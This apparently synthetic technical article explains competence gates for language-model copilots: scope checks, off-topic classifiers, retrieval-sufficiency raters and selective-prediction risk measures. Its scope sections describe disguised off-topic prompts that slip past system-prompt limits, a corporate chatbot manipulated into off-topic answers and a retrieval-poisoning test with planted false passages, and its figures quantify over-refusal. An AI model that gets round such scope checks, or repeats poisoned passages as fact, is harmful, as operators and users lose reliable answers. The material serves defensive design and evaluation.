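# Competence gating for language-model copilots: deciding whether an answer can be supported before it is released

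## What a competence gate decides

A competence gate is a software layer around a language-model assistant that determines, for each question a user asks, whether the assistant can support an answer. The gate releases supported answers and replaces the others with a message saying that the assistant can't support an answer. This layer is needed because language models write fluently even when they have nothing to base an answer on. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, lists false information, unwarranted certainty and answers from incomplete information among the results.

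A copilot is a language-model assistant that answers questions or drafts work for a person in a defined job or product. *Design and evaluation of AI copilots* (Furmakiewicz, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Microsoft built for retailers. A system prompt, a text of standing instructions, sets the model's role. Plugins fetch data or carry out actions, and a software layer called the orchestrator passes messages between the user, the model and the plugins. When a shopper asks for a red dress, the model outputs the name of a product-search function with the values "red" and "dress". The orchestrator runs the search, and a second call to the model turns the results into a reply. Every step passes through the orchestrator, so a builder can insert a check there.

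Many copilots answer from material the model never saw in training, such as a company's policies or current catalogue. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the copilot fetches documents for a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The documents may come from public web pages, private collections or knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*). RAG makes a gate easier to build because a program can compare the answer with the fetched documents.

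### One question, three places for a check

Suppose a company runs a copilot that may answer employees' benefits questions only from the company's plan documents. An employee asks whether the dental plan covers their daughter's braces.

An employee asks a benefits copilot whether the dental plan covers orthodontic treatment for children. A check can run on the question alone, before any search. The question passes because it concerns benefits, whereas a request for help with a tax return would not. The copilot then retrieves the summary of the dental plan, and a second check looks for enough information in it to give a definite answer. The summary covers orthodontic treatment for employees but doesn't mention their children, so the copilot searches again with "dependants" among its terms. It finds the right schedule, under which the plan pays half the cost for children under 19. The model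 then drafts a reply that gives the age limit as 21. Only a check of the draft against the schedule can catch this error. Without that check, the parent of a 20-year-old might book the treatment and learn only from the bill that the plan doesn't cover it.

Both earlier checks worked correctly in this story and the draft was still wrong, which is the main reason for having more than one check. A builder can also attach a confidence score to the draft, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. This may help where a comparison with the sources is inconclusive.

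Wen and colleagues similarly sort the published methods by whether they act on the input, during generation or on the output. Methods that act during generation mostly use signals from the model itself, such as its internal state or the probabilities it assigns to words. In a RAG copilot, the gate can also inspect the retrieved documents, which a person can inspect too.

The position of a check limits what it can detect. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of predictive models in general, distinguishes a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the model from one that examines the model's output. The filter works with any model and avoids running it on hopeless cases, but it can't catch mistakes in the output. A rejector that examines the output can catch them, but it is only as good as its confidence measure. Builders can also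 train the rejection into the model, but then they can't separate its effect from that of the prediction. For the braces question, the filter would have missed the error, though it would have required almost no computation.

The gate has five possible outcomes, the simplest of which is releasing the answer. A failed check need not end the exchange, because the gate can search again, as in the example, or ask the user for a missing detail. If a shopper's opening request fits no plugin, the retail copilot asks for clarification and tries once more. The experimental gate in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) returns a fixed abstention message when it fires on a single question, but in a longer conversation it makes the same model ask one question about the most important missing constraint. The gate can also hand the matter to a person, which for the employee would mean someone in the benefits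 office, preferably with the draft and the schedule attached. Finally, it can show a lack-of-competence notice, which tells the user that the copilot cannot support an answer. Microsoft's *Copilot in PowerPoint*, a published design example, shows a notice that also points the user to actions the product does support.

### Abstention, refusal and some neighbouring gates

For a competence gate, abstention means not answering because knowledge or evidence is missing. Wen and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query. Their framework scores whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any of these scores is zero.

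A competence gate assesses answerability and confidence, and leaves harmful requests to a separate safety filter. If an employee asks how to forge a sick note, the copilot should decline even if it could answer perfectly, and better documents wouldn't change that. If an employee asks about cover for hearing aids and no document mentions them, adding one that does solves the problem. Logging the two cases together makes it harder for maintainers to see what needs fixing. Users should also know whether their request was improper or the copilot lacked the information.

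Software teams also use "gate" for the tests that a new version must pass before release. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a similar "compliance gate", which excludes a language model from a given use as long as its score on any criterion is below a set minimum. Both gates apply to a whole system and depend on its general performance. A model that is right nine times in ten may deserve to pass them, and the competence gate then has to identify the one answer in ten that is wrong.

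The term "competence gating" has no settled meaning. In *AllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents allocate tools, a competence gate is an entry test that decides whether a model's results count in the experiment. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) uses "decision gate" for a point where a program has a model pick one of a few declared options and acts on the choice without human involvement. *Q-Layer governance of response conditions* (2026) is closer to the meaning used here. It describes a "qualification layer" that allows three outputs: an authorised answer, a request for clarification and a legitimate non-response. It sets out rules but contains no test results. Most of the evidence is in work on abstention, selective prediction and selective answering (where a separate component makes the decision after the model has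 drafted an answer), so those terms are more useful when searching for experiments.

### From rejected characters to withheld answers

The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1957 paper *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* discusses a machine that reads numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise distort the signal, so the machine sometimes mistakes one character for another. In a simple design, the machine scores each possible character and picks the one with the highest score. Chow noted that such a machine could reject a character whenever the two highest scores were too close.

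Chow then treated rejection as another decision the machine could make, alongside choosing a character, and proposed to judge a system by its error rate at a given rejection rate. Where some mistakes were worse than others, expected loss replaced the error rate. A later paper by Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that Chow derived the tradeoff for a known likelihood ratio, which means that the designer already knows how probable each signal is under each character. Most builders don't know this. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener brought the subject into learning theory, where a system must work from examples.

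Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to modern networks. Their selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier f with a function g that returns 1 or 0 for each input x. The system outputs f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "don't know" when g(x) = 0. In their experiments, g compares a confidence score with a threshold, so raising the threshold rejects more inputs. In one test, on small photographs in ten classes, the network alone was right about 93.5 per cent of the time. Lowering the target error from 5 to 1 per cent reduced the share of test images the system answered from 96 to 79 per cent, and the measured error from 4.9 to 0.9 per cent. The network was the same at both settings, so the lower error came entirely from leaving more images unanswered.

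The analogy with copilots is only partial, because a question put to a copilot may have no right answer to find. Chow's machine chose from a known set of characters, and each photograph belonged to one of ten classes, so a right answer always existed. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model has not captured the true relation, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in its training data. An out-of-scope question resembles a novel input, but an ordinary benefits question that no document answers fits less well. It is closest to a form of ambiguity that their survey attributes to missing features, where the input lacks the information needed for an answer and more training does not help.

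### The benefits copilot in numbers

An invented log of 1,000 questions to the benefits copilot illustrates the definitions. Here, a question is answerable if it has a correct answer, rests on no false premise, and can be answered from the copilot's documents, the only source this copilot may use. Without a gate, the copilot answers all 1,000 questions.

| Kind of question | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
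|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the copilot's scope | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| In scope, but no document answers it | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Answerable | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 630 | 370 |

The base error rate is the share of answers that would be wrong if the copilot answered every question, in this case 37 per cent. This figure counts any answer to the 300 questions in the top two rows as wrong, though some would happen to be true. If a quarter were true, counting only false answers would give 29.5 per cent. The stricter convention suits a copilot whose answers need support, and it has a precedent in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which treats the correctness of an answer and the answerability of a question separately. In one of its tests, models are asked for facts outside their reliable competence, such as the capital of Nauru or Comoros, and any answer counts as an error, even a true one.

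Of this copilot's 370 wrong answers, 300 (about 81 per cent) are to questions it should not have answered. A team that tested it only on answerable questions would miss these and measure an error rate of only 10 per cent. A better language model that still answered every question could remove at most the other 70 errors.

Two measures describe what a gate does to such a log. Coverage is the share of all questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. If N questions arrive and the copilot releases A answers, W of them wrong, coverage is c = A/N and risk is r = W/A. The base error rate, r₀, is the risk at full coverage. Neither measure is enough alone, and *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why by comparing two imaginary models. The first answers 5 per cent of questions and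 gets 99 per cent of those right, while the second answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. Of all questions, the first model answers 0.05 per cent wrongly and just under 5 per cent correctly, and the second answers 8 per cent wrongly and 72 per cent correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99 per cent accuracy if it released only its most confident answers.

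Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula that shows when withholding helps. For a gate that leaves the drafts themselves unchanged, it reduces to

r = (r₀ − (1 − c)q) / c

where q is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. If the gate withholds at random, q equals r₀ and the risk stays at r₀. In the benefits log, stopping half the answers at random would leave about 185 wrong ones among 500, which is 37 per cent again. Users would see fewer wrong answers, but any answer they did see would be no more trustworthy than before. To lower the risk, the gate must pick out answers that are wrong more than 37 per cent of the time.

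The gate will also stop some of the 630 correct answers, which is called false withholding. A gate that only withholds cannot add to those answers. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tests a gate of this kind, which keeps a model's answer only if enough of 12 other models also answer the question, and never turns an abstention into an answer. Making it stricter can reduce answers to unanswerable questions, but abstentions on answerable ones can only stay the same or rise. For the benefits copilot, a flawless gate of this type would reach 63 per cent coverage at zero risk and could not go higher without releasing errors. Searching again or asking the user can raise that maximum, because each produces a new draft.

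Published figures for over-cautious systems often measure something slightly different. The over-conservativeness score in the survey by Wen and colleagues is the share of questions the system should have answered but abstained on, whatever it would have said. The flawless gate just described would score 70 out of 700, or 10 per cent, although every answer it stopped was wrong. Coverage figures also depend on which questions are counted. The routing comparison in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* reports the share of in-scope requests that a policy answers, and excludes all other requests. If the benefits copilot released only its 630 right answers, it would cover 63 per cent of all questions, 67 per cent of those in scope and 90 per cent of the answerable ones.

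## Screening questions outside the copilot's scope

A scope check decides, before any search, whether the copilot should try to answer a question. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, call a request off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope that the system prompt sets. Under that definition, the check can be no clearer than the written scope, and it can exclude almost nothing if the system prompt allows users to chat about anything.

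### Writing the scope down

A copilot's scope should state which topics it covers, who may ask, which documents it may rely on and which tasks it may perform. The benefits copilot, for example, might answer current employees' questions about their own health insurance, leave and pensions, using this year's plan documents. It could be allowed to explain a rule or find a form, but not to change an enrolment. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) includes scopes of this kind for 21 test assistants. Each gives the assistant's role, its allowed and forbidden behaviours, a standard reply for everything else, and sample answers and refusals.

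The samples matter because general wording rarely settles borderline cases. Suppose an employee asks whether the company's gym subsidy is taxable. The subsidy is a benefit and help with tax returns is out of scope, yet the plan document may well contain a sentence on tax. Or suppose a manager asks how much sick leave a team member has left. The topic fits, but the manager may have no right to the answer. The question's wording doesn't settle this, so the gate has to get the user's role from the login system. Another employee asks which of two dental plans would suit a family of four. The topic, the user and the documents all fit, but the employee wants a recommendation, and the scope may allow only a comparison.

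Broad topic bans make it harder to separate questions within a copilot's scope from those outside it. Moveworks' *Lifecycle of an Utterance*, which documents a workplace copilot, describes a policy of declining sensitive topics, including medical and financial ones. Read literally, the policy would exclude most of what people ask a benefits office.

The builder has to decide such cases one by one and add them to the scope as examples. If a question is doubtful, letting it through is usually safer, because the later checks will still run on it. Private data is the exception. The copilot should never retrieve another employee's leave record for someone without permission to see it, so access rights on the documents have to enforce that part of the scope.

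### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest scope check is to instruct the copilot's own model to refuse anything outside the written scope. This needs no training data and only slightly lengthens the prompt on each call, but nothing enforces the instruction. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that someone got a chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap.

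Lei and colleagues measured how well models follow such instructions. They gave each model the 21 scopes in turn and asked it in-scope, off-topic and disguised off-topic questions. The in-scope test had 50 questions per assistant. The off-topic test had 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models covering many school and university subjects. For the disguised test, a Llama model rewrote each off-topic question to sound like part of the assistant's job while still asking for the same thing. For example, an assistant that books medical appointments should refuse to write "8 and 2 over 4" as an improper fraction. In the disguised version, the user wants the same number converted for a compliance audit.

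The table gives the English results as percentages. The last two columns show the effect of a prompt fix, explained below, on the models for which Lei and colleagues report it.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | In-scope accepted, with fix | Disguised refused, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | – | – |
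| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 98.2 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 56.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.6 | 81.9 | 24.0 | 86.2 | 96.8 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 37.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 98.3 | 85.4 |

Two of the large commercial models refused at least 95 per cent of both the plain and the disguised off-topic questions. Cheaper models were much less predictable. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8 per cent of the plain questions but 78 per cent of the disguised ones. A builder who switches to a smaller model to save money therefore can't assume that the old system prompt will still screen out off-topic questions.

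In a test with a human-resources assistant, models also refused fewer plain out-of-scope questions after answering a disguised one in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on the plain questions fell from 99.6 to 53 per cent, and Qwen-3 (30B)'s fell from 99.9 to 81 per cent. A separate check that receives only the latest question avoids this problem, but it can't interpret a follow-up such as "And for my son?" unless the gate first rewrites it as a complete question.

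The fix in the table, which Lei and colleagues call P-ground, adds a sentence after the user's question telling the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" before it responds. Llama-3.3 improved greatly with P-ground and rejected few additional in-scope questions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected over 40 per cent of in-scope questions, and Mistral (24B) accepted only 19 per cent of them in Hindi, down from 67 per cent. Their other fix, Q-ground, has the model restate the question in its shortest form and then respond. With Q-ground, Flash-Lite still accepted 82 per cent of in-scope questions and refused 71 per cent of disguised ones. The two fixes worked about equally well on GPT-5. Neither is safe to add without measuring its effect on in-scope questions in every language the copilot serves.

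Newer models have since replaced the 2024 and 2025 models in these figures, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The test's design will stay relevant for longer, but its main limitation is that it leaves out borderline questions. The exam questions are far removed from any assistant's job, and the researchers replaced any in-scope question that one of their three annotators judged out of scope, so the gym-subsidy question would not have been included. A model with a high score may also still answer out-of-scope questions that are better disguised, and Lei and colleagues show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answering outside their scope.

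A builder who controls the model's weights can train the model to refuse out-of-scope questions. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compares prompting with several kinds of training and reports that ordinary fine-tuning on example refusals works best if the examples of irrelevant requests are diverse. With less diverse examples, Circuit Breakers, a technique first proposed for general alignment, does quite well.

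### Classifying the question first

An intent classifier is a small model that assigns each question to one purpose on a fixed list, such as "check leave balance", or to none. It runs before the copilot's model and needs labelled examples of every purpose.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares such a classifier, built on the small language model RoBERTa, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of intents. The test used CLINC150, a public test set with 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope questions. Recall, the share of out-of-scope questions caught, was 58 per cent for the classifier and 86 per cent for Claude.

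Claude caught more out-of-scope questions than the classifier but also wrongly stopped more in-scope ones, which the recall figures don't measure. The reported scores imply that the classifier wrongly stopped about 11 of the 4,500 in-scope questions, while Claude stopped about 158. If the same rates held for the invented benefits log, with its 60 out-of-scope and 940 in-scope questions, the classifier would stop about 35 out-of-scope questions and 2 in-scope ones, while Claude would stop about 51 and 33. The classifier's mistakes seem less harmful for a gate with further checks behind it, because a later check may still stop the 25 out-of-scope questions it misses, whereas an in-scope question stopped at the gate never gets a search.

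The classifier was also far faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per question against a median of 981 for Claude. Claude cost 25 cents per thousand questions. However, the classifier handles changes in scope badly. Rodrigues and Vas trained a classifier on half of the intents and tested it on the other half, where it scored zero because it had no labels for them. Claude scored about 94 per cent on both halves. If the company introduces pet insurance, someone must collect example questions and retrain the classifier, whereas a prompted model needs only one more line in its prompt.

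A gate can check scope by measuring the distance between texts, which doesn't depend on a trained list of labels. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The gate stores the embeddings of known in-scope questions and rejects a new question that lies too far from all of them. Matching by embeddings requires examples prepared in advance. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for a public-service assistant at mass gatherings, compares each query with about 520 labelled examples in English, Hindi and Marathi, covering 26 intents.

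The difficulty is deciding how far is too far. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, split the known questions for each intent into two clusters, since people phrase the same request in different ways. Each cluster gets its own radius

r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the cluster's questions and its centre, and λ controls how generous the border is. For a new question, the gate divides its distance d from each centre by that cluster's radius and takes the smallest result, s. It rejects the question if s is greater than 1. A question at distance 6 from a cluster with radius 5 gives 1.2 there, so it must fall inside some other cluster to pass.

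This method uses an embedding model with only 22 million parameters and no further training, though Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope examples to choose λ. On CLINC150, its F1 score for out-of-scope detection was 95 when a quarter of the intents were known and 87 when three quarters were. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of rejected questions that were out of scope. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a denser set of known questions overlapping more with the unknown ones. Some of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated, since it also depends on how common out-of-scope questions are in the test.

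Comparing a question with the system prompt, rather than with known questions, works poorly unless the builder trains a model to do it. Chua and colleagues caught only 42 per cent of off-topic requests with plain embedding similarity. They then had GPT-4o invent pairs of system prompts and user questions, and trained two small models on them. These caught 95 and 99 per cent of off-topic requests in the same synthetic test, and each took about 0.03 seconds per question on a modest graphics card. The approach suits a copilot that has no users yet. But even a well-trained model measures only resemblance, so it will pass the manager's question about a colleague's sick leave, which closely resembles an employee's question about their own.

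### Sending only the doubtful questions to a language model

A system can screen questions with a lightweight classifier and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built around a classifier that was already handling tens of thousands of user interactions a day. The classifier first ranks the known intents. A separate function then scores how poorly the question's embedding fits the patterns in the training data. If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's first choice. Otherwise, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters receives descriptions of the top three intents and picks one of them or "out of scope".

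The training required no out-of-scope questions. The researchers took a few known questions for each intent and made a second example from each question, which offered the model three wrong intents and gave "out of scope" as the right answer. On 6,492 real utterances from their own system, this raised recall for out-of-scope questions from 40 to 70 per cent when every utterance went to the Llama model. Precision stayed at about 51 per cent, so roughly half of the rejections were mistaken. Sending everything to the larger model brought no benefit over the cascade, with an overall F1 score of 0.850, compared with 0.857 for the cascade with a moderate threshold.

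The cascade misses out-of-scope questions that the classifier confidently misclassifies. On public data from a fitness retailer's chatbot, between 70 and 96 per cent of out-of-scope questions reached the Llama model, depending on the threshold. At the 70 per cent setting, the remaining 30 per cent could not be rejected. The threshold has to be low enough for most out-of-scope questions to count as uncertain, but lowering it adds delay and computation.

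Off-topic filters, a simpler check, also performed poorly on real questions at JPMorgan Chase. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested them on 200 queries to a chatbot about a cash-management product, 154 of them on-topic. A filter that let everything through would have been right 77 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, with a prompt written by another model, was right 72 per cent of the time. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, was right 76 per cent of the time.

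Accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that lets every query through can still score well. Lakara and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries, on which such a filter would get about 0.44. GPT-5.2 got 0.45 and the trained model did clearly better at 0.66, but neither comes near the 0.97 that Chua and colleagues obtained for off-topic requests with the much older GPT-4o mini on synthetic questions. Invented off-topic requests tend to be obvious, such as a demand for a Python program. A builder should collect real off-topic requests before trusting any of these methods.

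### Reading the model's internal features

The copilot's model processes the question before it writes anything, and its internal state during that step may show whether the question is unusual. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often name, such as "business acquisitions". The method keeps the ten most active features in each of the model's successive layers and counts, over many in-scope texts, which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. A new text gets a high anomaly score if its sequence of features is rare among those texts.

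The method needs only in-scope examples, but it also requires access to the model's internal activations and an autoencoder for each layer. The need for internal access rules out most commercial models offered through an API. The experiments used existing autoencoders with the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

When the scope was online newsgroup posts and the out-of-scope texts were sentences from film reviews, the smaller model could catch 95 per cent of the out-of-scope texts while rejecting 11 per cent of those in scope. An older method, which compares the probabilities from a base model and a version fine-tuned on the scope, rejected only 0.3 per cent. The new method did better on news articles, where the scope was one section, such as sport, and the out-of-scope texts came from the others. It did badly on CLINC150, where catching 95 per cent of out-of-scope questions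 would have meant rejecting 83 per cent of in-scope questions with the smaller model and 48 per cent with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features cannot distinguish 150 such narrow intents.

Some of the detector's other errors reflect an unclear scope more than a weakness in the detector, since no detector can settle cases that the written scope leaves open. When the scope was business news, the technology articles it wrongly accepted were mostly about company earnings, including one on Intel's profits. Many human editors would have filed them under business too.

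### A guarantee against off-topic answers

A well-crafted prompt can defeat any of these checks. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical bound that holds for every possible prompt. Its method, VALID, works on the drafted answer, so it requires generating at least one full draft. It adds a small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, to the copilot's main model L.

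The main model drafts an answer y to the prompt x. VALID releases the draft if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where L(y|x) is the probability of the draft under the main model, G(y) is its probability under the guide, N is its length in tokens (the units of text a model works with) and k is a threshold. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. A released answer must therefore satisfy L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y). Since there are at most T attempts, the chance that the whole system M outputs y obeys

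M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The guide never sees it, so no wording of the question can raise the bound.

If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, the bound for a ten-token answer with k = 2 and T = 1 is about 10⁻¹⁴, however the user phrases the request. Emde and colleagues describe a system that handles ten requests a second and may give at most one forbidden answer a year, which requires a bound of about 10⁻⁹.

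The guarantee is limited because the bound applies to each individual answer, and an off-topic reply can take countless forms. A thousand paraphrases with a bound of 10⁻⁹ each have a weaker combined bound of 10⁻⁶. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so the builder certifies the system against a finite sample and hopes the sample is representative. Tightening k also makes the system reject more legitimate answers.

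The certificate doesn't cover whether an answer is correct. In the braces example, the right and wrong age limits both produce ordinary sentences about benefits, so a guide model trained on such text would probably assign them similar probabilities.

### What a perfect scope check would leave

A perfect scope check would stop only the 60 out-of-scope questions in the benefits log. Of the remaining 940 answers, 310 would still be wrong, so the risk would fall only from 37 to 33 per cent. Of those 310 errors, 240 come from in-scope questions that have no answer in the copilot's documents, like the earlier one about hearing aids. An in-scope question can also rest on a false premise, for example by asking how to claim an allowance that the company has never offered.

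When a request passes the input checks but no plugin has the knowledge to serve it, Moveworks says its copilot may tell the user that it found nothing or offer to open a support ticket. The copilot also sometimes answers from the model's own memory without citations, though the company says this is rare for work-related questions. If a copilot may answer only from its documents, a competence gate has to stop such answers, and it cannot predict them from the question alone.

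## Checking whether the retrieved documents can answer the question

To catch the 240 unanswerable in-scope questions in the benefits log, the gate has to run after the search and compare each question with the retrieved text. As Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, a semantic search always returns its best few passages, even if nothing in the index answers the question, whereas a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page.

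### A close match can still lack the answer

Each retrieved passage has a similarity score, which measures how close its embedding is to the question's. The document check that needs the least compute withholds the answer if the best passage scores below a threshold. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested this check in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, using a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with no network connection. Their collection held 950 passages from 28 articles. They asked 100 questions that the passages answered, 100 about articles they had left out, and 100 that matched a passage's topic but that the passage did not answer. They set the threshold so that about nine in ten answerable questions would pass.

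| Kind of question | Mean similarity of the best passage | Share the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 9% |
| On topic, but unanswerable | 0.56 | 28% |
| Topic missing from the collection | 0.44 | 88% |

The gate worked well when the whole topic was missing, but much less well when the passages covered the topic without answering the question. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen question on a missing topic 97 per cent of the time. It scored higher than an on-topic unanswerable question only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The true value of the second figure may be somewhat higher, because nobody checked the on-topic questions against all 950 passages, and some passages might answer them.

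Most unanswerable questions to a benefits copilot are on topic. An employee who asks about hearing aids will get closely matching passages on hearing tests and medical equipment. If a similarity gate did as well on the benefits log as it did on the Raspberry Pi, it would let through about 173 of the 240 unanswerable questions and stop about 57 of the 630 right answers. Added after a perfect scope check, the gate would lower the risk only from 33 to 29 per cent.

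A passage on the right topic tends to contain a name or figure that could pass for an answer. The largest model on the Raspberry Pi, with 7 billion parameters, declined 71 per cent of the on-topic unanswerable questions by itself. In 22 of the 23 cases where it did answer, its answer matched a stretch of a retrieved passage. Adding the similarity gate and a check for empty replies raised the share declined to 84 per cent, but the gate reduced correct answers by 7 percentage points.

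Similarity is even less useful if the question rests on a false premise. In Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, the example is a user who believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks how it stops tumours. The closest passages are the ones that discuss cartilage and tumours together, and these may include pseudoscience that confirms the mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small scoring model to look for something other than similarity. They rewrite each training question in K biased ways, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?", and give document d the score

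s(d) = (number of rewrites the model answers correctly with d) / K

The scoring model learns to predict s(d) for new questions, and the system abstains if no document scores above a threshold. This covers false beliefs about a question that still has an answer. This method alone wouldn't show an employee that the allowance they want to claim doesn't exist.

### What makes context sufficient

A better test is whether someone who read the passages carefully could answer the question from them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the retrieved text, or context, as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. Here "plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a date for a question about a deadline. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

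Relevance is a weaker condition than sufficiency. A page on the company's eye-care plan is relevant to a question about the price limit for frames even if it never mentions the limit. A text entails a particular statement if it makes that statement true, so a program needs a proposed answer before it can test for entailment. Sufficiency requires only that the passages support some answer, so the gate can check it before the model drafts anything. Passages that entail an answer are sufficient, but sufficient passages may not entail the answer being tested, because that answer may be wrong.

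Many questions need facts from more than one passage. Suppose an employee asks how much leave a grade 5 engineer gets. One passage says that grade 5 engineers follow schedule B, and another says that schedule B gives 28 days. The two passages are sufficient only together. If the first passage mentioned only grade 5 managers, the passages would be insufficient, because the reader would have to guess that engineers follow the same schedule.

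An ambiguous question can still have sufficient context. "How long is the waiting period?" could refer to dental or optical cover. If the documents give six months for dental and three for optical, they separate the two readings and answer both, so Joren and colleagues would count them as sufficient. The copilot can then give both figures or ask which one the employee means. Ambiguous documents are more of a problem. If a company has offices in London and New York and a leaflet says only that the helpline closes at six, an employee in New York can't tell whether that means London or New York time. A second passage that places the helpline in London would resolve the ambiguity.

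Context can be sufficient and still be wrong. If an old leaflet lists 12 covered physiotherapy sessions and the plan now pays for 8, the leaflet is still sufficient context for the answer "12". Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this because a live system has no correct answer to compare with. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that a model had answered correctly and, for each one, added five short passages that all stated the same false answer. The model then got none of the 30 right. It gave the planted answer to 14, and 13 of those answers passed the similarity gate and two checks of the answer against the passages. A sufficiency check can't replace control over who may add documents and when old ones expire.

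### Rating sufficiency automatically

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the context paired with each question was sufficient to answer it. They prompted the model to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions in the user's question and any arithmetic. The model answers these in turn, then outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The prompt also includes the date of the question, which helps the model identify outdated material if the documents carry dates.

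The researchers compared the ratings with human labels on 115 cases, many of which had text that was closely related to the question but insufficient to answer it. With one worked example in the prompt, the rater agreed with the humans 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent without it. The reported precision and recall imply that the rater wrongly judged the text sufficient in about four cases and wrongly judged it insufficient in about four others. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96 per cent.

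A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88 per cent. It accepts only short inputs, so the researchers cut the documents into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the context as sufficient if any single chunk was. A gate that uses this method will block answers that depend on two distant passages, such as the one about the engineer's leave.

Suppose the better rater made errors at the same rates on the benefits log, and the search always found the right document if there was one. The rater would let through about 18 of the 240 unanswerable questions and stop about 45 of the 700 answerable ones, 41 of which would have received right answers. The copilot would release about 673 answers, of which 84 would be wrong. That is a risk of about 12 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the similarity gate. Most of the remaining errors would be wrong answers to questions that the retrieved documents could answer.

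### Right answers from insufficient documents

The same study used its rater to examine how large models from 2024 behaved with retrieved documents. Giving the models documents made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Some of this fall is welcome because the documents made many questions answerable, but the models also answered when the documents were insufficient. The table gives their results, in per cent, on a set of difficult questions for which people had labelled the context.

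| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
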